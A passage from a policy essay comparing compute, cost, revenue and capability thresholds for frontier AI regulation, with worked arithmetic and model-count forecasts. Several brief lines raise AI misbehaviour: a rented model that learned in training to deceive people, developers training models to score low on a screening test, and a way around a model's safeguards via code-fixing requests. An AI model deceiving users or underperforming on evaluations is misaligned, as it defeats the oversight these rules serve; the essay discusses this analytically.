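| $4.00 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 operations |
| $2.00 | 1.4 × 10^26 | $100 million |
| $1.00 | 2.9 × 10^26 | $100 million |
| $0.20 | 1.4 × 10^27 | $100 million |

The two conditions coincide at a chip rental price of $2.88 an hour. Below that price, the dollar condition sets the limit, and the amount of compute a developer can use without coming under the bill rises as the price falls. A chip that does twice the work for the same rent has the same effect as halving the price. If the price of an operation halved every two years, the amount of compute allowed under the dollar condition would rise by a power of ten in under seven years without any amendment.

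A dollar threshold therefore limits a rule to developers who can afford to comply with it, even if the danger depends on the number of operations rather than their cost. Once an H100 rents for less than 29 cents an hour, a developer could train a model with 10^27 operations, the amount at which Aguirre wanted to forbid training, for less than SB 1047's $100 million threshold, and the bill would not have applied. Cost and ability can already diverge widely. DeepSeek-V3's main training run cost about $5.3 million at $2 per GPU-hour, a twentieth of the threshold, yet the model outperforms Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks.

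Cost is also harder to determine than a count of operations. One company rents chips at the list price, another gets a discount, and a third owns its data centres. Bommasani and colleagues think monetary cost is difficult to calibrate across developers for this kind of reason. SB 1047 addressed this problem by basing cost on average market prices for cloud computing, regardless of what developers had paid.

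Regulators must also decide which work to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game a threshold if the rules let them leave out repeated computations and discarded branches of development. It recommends counting both, along with preparing data and training any larger "teacher" model that the new one imitates. At Clark's prices, what is counted determines whether a model trained with 10^26 operations crosses the threshold. The run costs $69 million without his allowance for bugs and breakdowns, and $104 million with it.

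### Thresholds on the size of the company

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, has a condition on the developer's revenue but none on the model's cost. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and send California summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, as the National Law Review explains.

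According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework would cover developers of very large models whose yearly revenue from AI alone is above $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget is above $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the members of Congress Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, also uses revenue and AI spending. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes it as a federal version of the California and New York laws, with a full licensing scheme only for companies above very large thresholds for both revenue and AI spending.

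A law that covers only developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold exempts any developer that falls below either one. The table shows which threshold exempts each of three hypothetical developers. All of their revenue comes from AI, and the last column assumes that Anthropic's draft bill combines its threshold of 10^25 operations with the framework's size test.

| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue | AI research spending | Large developer under SB 53? | Covered by Anthropic's proposal? |
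|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | 8 × 10^25 | $20 billion | $10 billion | No, too little compute | Yes |
| Well-funded startup | 3 × 10^26 | $40 million | $600 million | No, too little revenue | No, too little revenue and spending |
| Open-weight developer | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | $1.5 billion | No, too little revenue | Yes, because of its spending |

None of the three would be a large frontier developer under California's SB 53. The lab has no duties under the law, although it is by far the richest, while the other two have the lighter duties of ordinary frontier developers. The law would still not cover the lab if the revenue condition were lowered to zero. Lowering the compute threshold to 5 × 10^25 would bring the lab in but would not change the startup's duties.

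The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 therefore matters more than the dollar figures for companies that already earn billions from AI. The reverse is true for a startup funded by investors. A run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $70 million to $200 million, depending on the assumptions, and a startup can raise that long before it earns $500 million a year. Anthropic's alternative test on research spending is meant to cover such a developer, but its $1 billion threshold is too high to include the startup in the table.

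An open-weight developer such as DeepSeek publishes its model's parameters, so anyone can run the model without paying the developer. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to how many people use its work. DeepSeek's V3, trained with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, is below every compute threshold in these laws, so the company's revenue makes no difference. If DeepSeek trains a much larger model, Anthropic's spending test could well apply, because the company raised $7.5 billion in June at a valuation of $50 billion, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #173*. Meta's advertising business puts its revenue far above $500 million, so only compute determines its status under SB 53, and Llama 3.1 405B is below that law's compute threshold.

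A revenue test also relies on past revenue. A company that goes from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as a large developer in California until January 2028. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill that would require companies to be able to shut a model down in an emergency. Coverage depends on a model's past revenue, so the bill would not cover any new model at first, and he thinks the first day is the most dangerous. He expects Congress to fix this by using anticipated revenue or the company's total revenue.

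### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, a policy writer, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan would make the company the main subject of the law. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the statute can cover a fast-growing company even if it spent less than that the year before. They count five to ten firms at the frontier in the United States.

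Part of their case concerns dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models might also be dangerous only together. In one of their examples, a highly capable agent lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, but a much weaker model from the same developer has it. A compute threshold applied to each model separately could miss that combination.

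They also doubt that lawmakers can define a model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them, and connect them to new tools, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify when a changed model becomes a new one. A law that regulates the company avoids this question. It can require regular reports on everything the company is training or running, plus a report whenever the company makes a decision likely to produce a large gain in ability.

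American regulators approve individual drugs, because a drug company makes the same pill for years. Much of bank regulation applies to the bank itself, because its products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. The comparison is persuasive for models that a company runs on its own servers and can alter at any time. It is weaker for a published model, which is like a pill that has left the factory in that its developer can no longer monitor or withdraw it.

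Bommasani and colleagues, writing a month earlier, advised against general tests of company size, which can miss small developers of important models. They point to DeepSeek, a small organisation that built a very influential model, and note that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were small by measures such as headcount. Such tests can also cover a very large company from another industry that is only trying AI out. A threshold on AI research spending avoids covering that company, but it still leaves out developers that get good results while spending little.

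Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach could miss developers behind the frontier if dangerous abilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer to this. They still think the leading companies would need separate rules. They are less worried that a company would split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, because banking and labour law already have ways of treating related firms as one, and so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. SB 53 also guards against such splitting by counting affiliates' revenue.

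They would also accept a mixed rule as an intermediate step, in which training one model above 10^26 operations brings all of a developer's activities under supervision. If Anthropic had trained one such model, the duties could extend to the Claude models below 10^26. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the government, and he has since moved to OpenAI, which any plausible version of the company test would cover.

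### What a model can do and where people use it

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) is the best-known official argument against compute as the measure. Newsom framed the question as whether to base regulation on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

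These are two separate proposals. The danger of a small specialised model depends on its capabilities, which can be tested before release, while the high-risk category concerns how a model is used. A weak model that screens loan applications is in a high-risk setting, but a model that could help build a biological weapon is dangerous even if its owner only writes advertisements with it. The message recommends an approach based on "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems but includes no test or threshold for either capabilities or use.

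Newsom has since moved much closer to SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. SB 53 kept that bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, and CalMatters reported that in September 2026 he asked state agencies how to require emergency shutdown and outside evaluation, both of which were in SB 1047. He seems to have changed his mind about these requirements, and to have accepted training compute as the measure when nobody offered him a workable replacement.

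Rules based on use cover far more organisations. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI systems, except small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system with a material effect on someone's access to services or jobs. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a firm might have needed an assessment to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm determines who sees it. Such rules also make the wrong party responsible for some dangers. For example, a business that rents a model has little chance of noticing if the model learned in training to deceive people.

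Counting users is simpler, and Bommasani and colleagues consider observed impact a promising basis for thresholds. But a model has no users until it is released, and the developer of an open-weight model may never know how many it has.

Most critics of compute would prefer to measure capability. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to the American limit on lead in toys, which is set at 100 parts per million and checked by laboratory tests. Outsiders can repeat such a test, but they cannot easily verify the training compute a developer reports. There is no agreement, however, on which AI tests are trustworthy enough or what score should count as dangerous.

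Timing is an even bigger problem for a capability threshold. A developer can test intermediate versions during training, but the abilities that matter may appear only near the end, after the developer has spent most of the money and made its decisions about data and security. A duty to protect a model's parameters from theft during training is of little use if the law applies only after training ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability threshold gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

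Testing every model is also expensive, as Transformer argued after the veto. If a thorough evaluation costs $500,000 and developers release 2,000 models a year, testing them all costs $1 billion, while testing the 20 trained with the most compute costs $10 million. These figures are invented, but the ratio between the two totals depends only on the share of models the filter removes. A regulator could first screen all 2,000 with a cheap automatic test, but developers might train their models to score low on it. Bommasani and colleagues similarly conclude that compute should not be the only measure but may work as a cheap first filter.

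The American government has recently tried to control models by capability without a written threshold. In June 2026 it used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after learning of a way around the model's safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, the method was to ask Fable to fix some code, which reveals where the code was weak, and older models easily found the same weaknesses. If he is right, officials could not separate the dangerous ability from an ordinary and useful one. Later that month the White House told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 over similar concerns and approved access one customer at a time. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim welcomed the government's action but noted that it had no defined standards for what makes a model safe to release. Both models were already finished when the government acted, which is consistent with the objection about timing.

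OpenAI has suggested a measure somewhere between compute and capability. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, it published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a way to follow progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Better algorithms lower it even if compute stays the same, so it reflects some of the improvements that "effective compute" is meant to account for. However, a legal threshold based on perplexity would be sensitive to small differences. By Hoffmann's formula, going from 10^25 to 10^26 operations lowers perplexity only from about 6.3 to 6.0, and the result depends on the text used for the test. A base model's perplexity also leaves out whatever the developer adds later through reinforcement learning.

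### Compute spent when a model is used

A model's performance can change after training ends, even though its training compute is fixed. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024 shortly before the veto, works through a problem at length before it answers, and it does better on many tasks when given more time. Other frontier developers soon copied the method. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this improvement with extra time is the clearest sign that training compute is a poor measure.

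Two of the six operations per parameter in the 6ND formula go into producing a prediction, so DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations for each token it writes. An answer of 500 tokens takes 3.7 × 10^13 operations. If a reasoning model of the same size writes 50,000 tokens of working first, it uses about a hundred times as much. The training total is 3.3 × 10^24 operations in both cases, so a law that counts only training compute treats them identically.

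Small models benefit too. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding within months. They are almost certain that the earlier o1-mini was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the arithmetic supports this. A Microsoft paper put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, though Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this figure could be wrong. A model of that size would need 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than ten times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

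In February 2025, Caputo (2025) saw increasing evidence that the era of ever larger pre-training runs was ending, which would seriously affect rules that depend on such runs. During that era, regulators could track chips and electricity to see who was scaling up, and could roughly predict how good the next model would be. The claim that the era was ending now looks overstated, given the compute estimates for Grok 4 and later models. The concern about regulation still holds in part, because large runs still identify the richest developers but are a less reliable guide to what a given model can do.

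The philosopher Toby Ord argued that month in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that governance by training thresholds would be derailed if developers spend the extra run-time compute mainly on serving customers. The effects are less clear, he wrote, if they spend it inside the company to train better models. A model can reason for a long time about many problems, and its developer can then train the next model to reach the same answers more quickly. European rules already count some of this internal compute, because the Commission includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, but they don't count the compute used in a customer's long reasoning session.

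Transformer suggested adding run-time compute to the total. It is hard to see how a law would do that for a single model, because the total would grow with the model's popularity. If 100 million people each drew 1,000 tokens a day from DeepSeek-V3, the compute used to run it would match the compute used to train it after about 15 months. If the law instead set a threshold for compute per answer, customers would determine whether a model crossed it, and anyone with enough chips could push an open-weight model over. Ball and Ramakrishnan foresee a further problem with models that keep learning in use. A definition of training that included all their computing would be too broad to separate capable models from weak ones.

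Some recent proposals count all of a company's computing, which avoids having to assign run-time compute to particular models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log everything its chips do, in chip-hours, whether for research or for customers. The logs would be used to verify a slowdown by showing how the company divides its compute. In their example, research on new capabilities takes 66 per cent of the compute without a slowdown and 20 per cent with one. They acknowledge that a determined company could cheat the basic version, and estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. They also have to weight the hours by type of chip, because a new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one. California's expert panel has recommended that developers disclose a narrower figure, the amount of computing they use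 to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Neither measure has a threshold yet.

### Round numbers in dollars

The thresholds set in dollars are as round as those counted in operations. SB 1047's $100 million is 10^8, and the $1 billion in Anthropic's framework and in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute is 10^9. The $500 million in SB 53 is half of a power of ten. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their amount is only an illustration. The older laws that Bommasani and colleagues cite as precedents also use round figures. Federal record-keeping rules exempt businesses with less than $500,000 in revenue, and banks with $250 billion in assets get extra supervision.

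A dollar threshold is easier to justify in one way, because a legislator can compare the estimated cost of the duties with a company's revenue. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million line and 5 per cent for one at $100 million. No similar calculation connects 10^26 operations to a level of danger. But the calculation only shows who can afford the duties, and a legislator would still have to decide whether 5 per cent is too much.

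## Whether closer spacing would change which models are covered

A legislature could keep a logarithmic scale but use finer steps than whole powers of ten, the simplest being half a power. That would put a threshold between 10^25 and 10^26 at 10^25.5, or about 3.2 × 10^25, while the arithmetic midpoint is 5.5 × 10^25. In mid-2025, eleven models with public compute estimates were above 3.2 × 10^25 and only three were above 5.5 × 10^25, so a drafter who wanted a threshold "halfway" between the two powers would have had to specify which midpoint.

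### Models that change sides

These counts come from a list Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025. It includes 33 publicly announced models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, with estimates for 25 of them. The other eight are from OpenAI and Google. The table shows how many of the 25 would meet each of several possible thresholds, and how many companies trained them.

| Threshold | Models at or above it | Developers with at least one |
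|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | 12 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | 8 |
| 3.2 × 10^25 (halfway by ratio) | 11 | 6 |
| 5.5 × 10^25 (halfway by subtraction) | 3 | 3 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 2 |

Raising the European threshold by half an order of magnitude, from 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^25, would have released 14 of the 25 models from the EU's systemic-risk rules. They include GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-2, which was just below the new threshold at 3.0 × 10^25. Their developers would mostly have stayed under the rules because of other models, but six companies would have dropped out altogether: Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Nvidia and Mistral. Mistral, Europe's best-known AI company, was the only European developer on the list, with estimates of 1.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 for its successor.

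Two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were above the American threshold of 10^26. Lowering it by half a step would have added nine more: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 405B, GLM-4-Plus from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training. In the three American states, a company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the threshold, so the number of companies matters more there than the number of models. The lower threshold would have raised the number of companies from two to six.

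The spacing did matter in 2025, at least on paper, partly because the best models were bunched in the middle of the interval. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Three times GPT-4's estimate is about 6.3 × 10^25. Five of the eleven models above the halfway point have estimates between 3.4 and 3.8 × 10^25, and a threshold of 4 × 10^25 would have missed all five.

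But compute estimates are too rough to support such fine distinctions. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, gives 90 per cent intervals that extend a factor of three in either direction for a "confident" estimate, ten for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. Half a power of ten is a factor of 3.16, about the same as the margin of error for a "confident" estimate.

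Many of the estimates are also inferred from test scores, because the developers had published too little for a direct calculation. Epoch AI checked this method on models whose compute is known and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. Two checks put Llama 3.1 405B at 2.6 × 10^25 and 4.6 × 10^25, which are on opposite sides of the halfway point. The true figure is 3.8 × 10^25. The method also put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, enough for the European rule to cover it, but its actual compute was 7.9 × 10^24.

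Estimates for GPT-4.5 fall on both sides of the American threshold. The list gives it 6.4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. A few months later, Epoch AI used $200 million as a rough cost for its pre-training. At Clark's prices, with his allowance for failures, that buys about 1.9 × 10^26 operations, which is above it. Another 22 models may or may not belong on the list, more than the 14 that half a step would have removed. Developers know their own totals far better than outsiders do, so a finer legal threshold could still work, but outsiders can't say with much confidence which models it would cover.

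There is still a practical argument for half steps. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26. In mid-2025, that would have cut the number of covered models from 25 to two, counting only models with compute estimates. If the Commission had found 25 too many and two too few, it could have chosen 3 × 10^25 and covered about a dozen, within the range of 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues thought a threshold should pick out.

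### How the effect changes as training runs grow

The choice between the European threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26 made a bigger difference a few months earlier. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counted around 20 models above 10^25 at the end of December 2024 and none above 10^26, so only the European threshold covered the leading models of the day. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26. The mid-2025 list has estimates for 18 models released by the end of 2024, and five of those are above the halfway point.

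Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, use data on past training runs to forecast how many models will be above each threshold by the end of 2028. They extrapolate total training compute, divide each year's total among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in earlier years, and count the models above each threshold. The forecast therefore assumes that total training compute will keep growing and that developers will keep dividing it between large and small models much as they have.

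"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148. In the forecast, more new models exceed each threshold each year than the year before.

Dividing 81 by 165 gives 0.49, so moving the threshold up a whole power of ten would roughly halve the number of models covered. If each half of the step removes the same proportion, half a step keeps the square root of 0.49, which is 0.70. The calculation for a threshold of 3.2 × 10^25 is then

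165 × 0.70 ≈ 116 models.

By this estimate, raising the European threshold by half an order of magnitude would remove 30 per cent of the models it covers, and lowering the American threshold by the same amount would add 43 per cent. Doubling a threshold would remove about 19 per cent. The results are similar at the ends of the two intervals, where raising a threshold by half an order of magnitude would remove 34 per cent of models using the lower ends and 30 per cent using the upper ends.

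The assumption of equal proportions is probably a little wrong. In the mid-2025 data, 44 per cent of the models remained after the first half of the step, and only 18 per cent of those remained after the second half. If the numbers still fall more steeply towards the top in 2028, the count at 3.2 × 10^25 will be somewhat above 116, and the finer spacing will matter even less.

| Date | Above 10^25 | Above 3.2 × 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Share kept after half a step up from 10^25 |
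|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024, models with estimates | 18 | 5 | 0 | 28 per cent |
| Mid-2025, models with estimates | 25 | 11 | 2 | 44 per cent |
| End of 2028, median forecast | 165 | about 116 | 81 | 70 per cent |

The share rises because few models are close to the largest training run. When that run is only a little above a threshold, raising the threshold slightly removes most of the models it covered. Once the largest run is far above both 10^25 and 10^26, most new large models pass both, so it matters much less which one the law uses. The number of models affected still grows, however. Raising the threshold by half a step would have removed 13 models from coverage at the end of 2024 and would remove about 49 in 2028. That many reports would be a lot of work for the office that has to read them.

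The forecast's upper bound for the number of models above 10^25 is three times its lower bound, while moving the threshold by a whole power of ten changes the number by a factor of two. A legislator who wants the rules to cover a particular number of models in 2028 therefore can't ensure that by choosing the threshold more finely today.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced about two models a month above 10^25 during 2024. Going from 33 models in mid-2025 to the forecast 165 by the end of 2028 would require about three a month. At two a month, the total would be 117, in the lower part of Kumar and Manning's interval. In April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, which suggests the rate has gone up.

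Epoch AI's forecast for 10^26 points to faster growth than Kumar and Manning's. It projects about 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027 (10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one) and 235 by 2030. A constant growth rate between those dates gives about 118 at the end of 2028, which is higher than Kumar and Manning's 81 but within their interval. Both forecasts are hard to check against 2026 because the companies with the largest models mostly keep their compute totals secret.

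How a law defines a single model could affect coverage more than moving the threshold by half a power of ten. Epoch AI counts each new pre-training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built on it, are a single entry. Its projections also include only models it considers notable. For a threshold far below the largest training runs, it thinks the full number could be four times as high. At 10^23, the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, it knew of 324 models and considered 156 of them notable. If a law treated every substantially retrained version as a new model, it would cover more models than these forecasts suggest, wherever the threshold was.

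Kumar and Manning also tested frontier-connected thresholds, which move with the largest training run so far. If a rule covers every model within one order of magnitude of that run, their median forecast stays between 14 and 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI's projection of notable models in the same band is lower and rises slowly to 11 in 2030.

Spacing would matter more for a threshold set relative to the largest training run than for a fixed one, because a relative threshold would always be close to the top of the range. Grok-3 was the largest run on the mid-2025 list, at 4.6 × 10^26. Six models with estimates were within a factor of ten of it, and only two were within a factor of 3.16, or half an order of magnitude. Using the narrower range would have removed two-thirds of the models covered, and the same would tend to happen every year.

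### Rules that already use other numbers

SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was almost exactly halfway between 10^25 and 10^26 on a logarithmic scale. A copy of another developer's covered model that was fine-tuned with less compute than this was a "covered model derivative" and remained largely the original developer's responsibility, but a company that used more compute to fine-tune the model took over responsibility for it.

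The bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations didn't match its $10 million condition very well. By Clark's estimate, that much compute cost about $21 million before any allowance for failures. The dollar condition would have made a difference only if an H100 rented for less than 96 cents an hour. Pistillo and Villalobos note that a state agency was to update the thresholds from January 2027, so even the finer number was subject to revision.

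A fixed figure of this kind is also a bigger change for a model trained with less compute. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations adds 30 per cent to the compute of a model that took 10^26 to train, but only 3 per cent to that of one that took 10^27. The European Commission's one-third rule avoids this by using a share of the original model's training compute. A third comes to 1.3 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B and 1.1 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3. A company that doesn't know the original total, and can't estimate it, uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

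Other proposals set the fraction lower. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that the United States count fine-tuning once it passes 15 per cent of the original training compute, because they found a statistically significant gain in performance at 14.4 per cent. Theirs is one of the few figures in this field based on a measurement, although the gain was only about 2 per cent. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the international agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would forbid post-training above 10^23 operations, a tenth of their general cap. These rules have different purposes, but each needs a threshold for how much later training is a lot, and the thresholds range from a tenth to a third. A drafter limited to powers of ten could have chosen only a tenth or the whole.

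American export controls on chips went further from round numbers. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. It scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

312 × 16 = 4,992

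The limit was just low enough to include the A100, presumably by design, and a power of ten would have been worse in this case. A limit of 10,000 would have missed the A100 and covered only the newer H100, which scores about 15,800. A limit of 1,000 would also have covered the V100, a 2017 chip that scores 2,000.

The precision was useful because officials could read each chip's score from a data sheet and knew which product they wanted to control. Neither is true of a training threshold that has to apply to models nobody has built yet.

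Even so, the precise limit didn't last long. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which matched the A100's computing speed but exchanged data at only 400. A year later the department dropped the data-exchange condition and added lower limits, one of them at 2,400, that depended on how densely a chip packed its computing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 anyway.

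The limits on exporting supercomputers had changed even more often. Officials set them in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, which measures speed rather than a total. They closely controlled computers above 195 MTOPS in 1993 and above 1,500 in 1994. From 1996 the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia was 7,000. It reached 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, with smaller changes in between. In 2006 the department replaced MTOPS with another measure.

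Over those nine years the limit rose by a factor of almost a thousand, and none of the figures was a power of ten. Officials could have covered the same range with three tenfold increases. The limit would then sometimes have been about three times too high or too low, which would have hurt manufacturers trying to sell ordinary servers abroad. Finer numbers let the government follow the market more closely, but that seems to be their only advantage, and they weren't obviously better justified. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the latest increase and called for a more thorough analysis to support such changes.

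The frequent revisions were needed because computers were getting faster, not because the numbers were finer. A limit of 10,000 MTOPS would also have gone out of date, as one of 7,000 did. Spacing does affect how large each correction has to be. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute grows by half a power of ten in between eight and nine months, and by a whole one in about 17 months. Half steps are therefore useful to an authority that can revise its figure every year, but of very little use if it can do so only every five years.

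### Stopping just below the line

Any threshold gives a developer whose planned training run is slightly above it a reason to shrink the run, since this avoids the duties and may make the model only slightly weaker. Under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26 raises the reducible part of the model's loss by about 1.5 per cent. Cutting one from 2 × 10^26 raises it by 11 per cent. Cutting one from 10^27 raises it by 43 per cent, so a developer that far above the threshold would have to accept a much weaker model.

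Developers have a reason to stay just under a threshold whether or not it is a power of ten. A developer planning to use 3.5 × 10^25 would have as much reason to stay under a threshold of 3.2 × 10^25 as one planning 1.1 × 10^26 would have to stay under 10^26. Closer spacing would help only if a law used the extra thresholds to add duties in steps. The law might then require a notification at 10^25, a safety plan at 3 × 10^25 and an audit at 10^26, so a developer would gain less by staying under any one of them. However, developers would also have more thresholds to stay under, and the regulator would have more borderline cases to check.

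Firms respond to thresholds like this when the duties are heavy enough. In France, a company with 50 employees has many legal obligations that one with 49 does not. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that unusually many firms there had just under 50 employees. Nvidia's H20 chip is an even clearer case, since its score is 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 limit.

A developer can also stay below a line without accepting a weaker model. Pistillo and Villalobos examine several ways to improve a model that add little or nothing to the compute a law counts. They quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that a compute threshold "incentivizes providers to optimize models to fall under the threshold". *Beyond Training* (2026) makes a similar argument about compute used after training, which carried no duties under either the EU AI Act or Biden's order. Pistillo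 and Villalobos estimate that some savings are as large as a factor of ten. If a developer can save that much, lowering the line by a factor of three won't bring the model back under the law. The two authors propose changing what regulators count, which seems right to me only as far as regulators can measure it.

No AI developer is publicly known to have held a training run below 10^25 or 10^26 operations to avoid a law. Meta reported using slightly under 10^25 operations for Movie Gen, a video model it announced in October 2024, a few months after the EU adopted the AI Act. But Meta had already far exceeded that threshold in July with Llama 3.1 405B, so keeping a video model below it would have gained the company little. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list shows no cluster of models just below 10^26. The highest estimate under that line is 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5. However, no law used 10^26 at the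 time, because Trump had revoked Biden's order and California had not yet passed SB 53.

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best-known case of a developer cutting its training compute, and the reasons were commercial. According to Epoch AI, new post-training methods let a developer spend about $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to match results that had previously taken $200 million and $2 million. Applying those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and more experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. The smaller run probably did not spare OpenAI any legal duties, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025, before California's law, and was probably still above the European threshold.

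Chips were also scarce. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them for a run of 10^27 operations. OpenAI would have had to dedicate about half its chips to the run for three months while also serving customers and running experiments. Neither account mentions regulation as a reason for the smaller runs.

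If a developer stopped just short of a threshold, outsiders would probably not notice, because an estimate with a factor-of-three error can't reliably distinguish a run of 9.5 × 10^25 operations from one of 2 × 10^26. European officials have a better chance of noticing, because they can ask for a provider's compute records even below 10^25. The American state laws don't require such records from a developer that has never trained a model above 10^26, so a company that stayed just below that threshold would not have to report its total.

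## How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

European negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, and the duties attached to it began to apply about 20 months later. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still showed in November 2026, the largest runs grew almost fifteenfold, more than a power of ten, before any company had to comply.

A fixed threshold goes out of date for two reasons. Developers train larger models, so a filter meant for a handful of models starts to catch dozens, which is a reason to raise the threshold. They also find better algorithms and data, which let a model below the threshold do what once took far more compute. This is a reason to lower it, since the abilities that worried legislators become available in models it doesn't cover.

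The two corrections would move the threshold in Biden's order in opposite directions. That threshold, 10^26 operations, was about five times the compute of the largest known training run at the time. Suppose the largest runs grow fivefold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. After three years, the threshold would have to be multiplied by 5^3, or 125, to stay at five times the largest run, which gives 1.25 × 10^28. To stay at the same level of ability, it would have to be divided by 3^3, or 27, which gives 3.7 × 10^24, a little more than DeepSeek-V3 used. The first figure is almost 3,400 times the second.

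The right correction depends on what the rule is for. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown draw a useful distinction between two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. More people can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and everyone's budget buys a better model than before (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new abilities first, and the same abilities spread to everyone else later.

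The access effect is large even on cautious assumptions. Clark estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $104 million. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023, or 3.3-fold over three years. Combined with the 27-fold gain from algorithms, this would cut the cost of the same ability to about $1.2 million.

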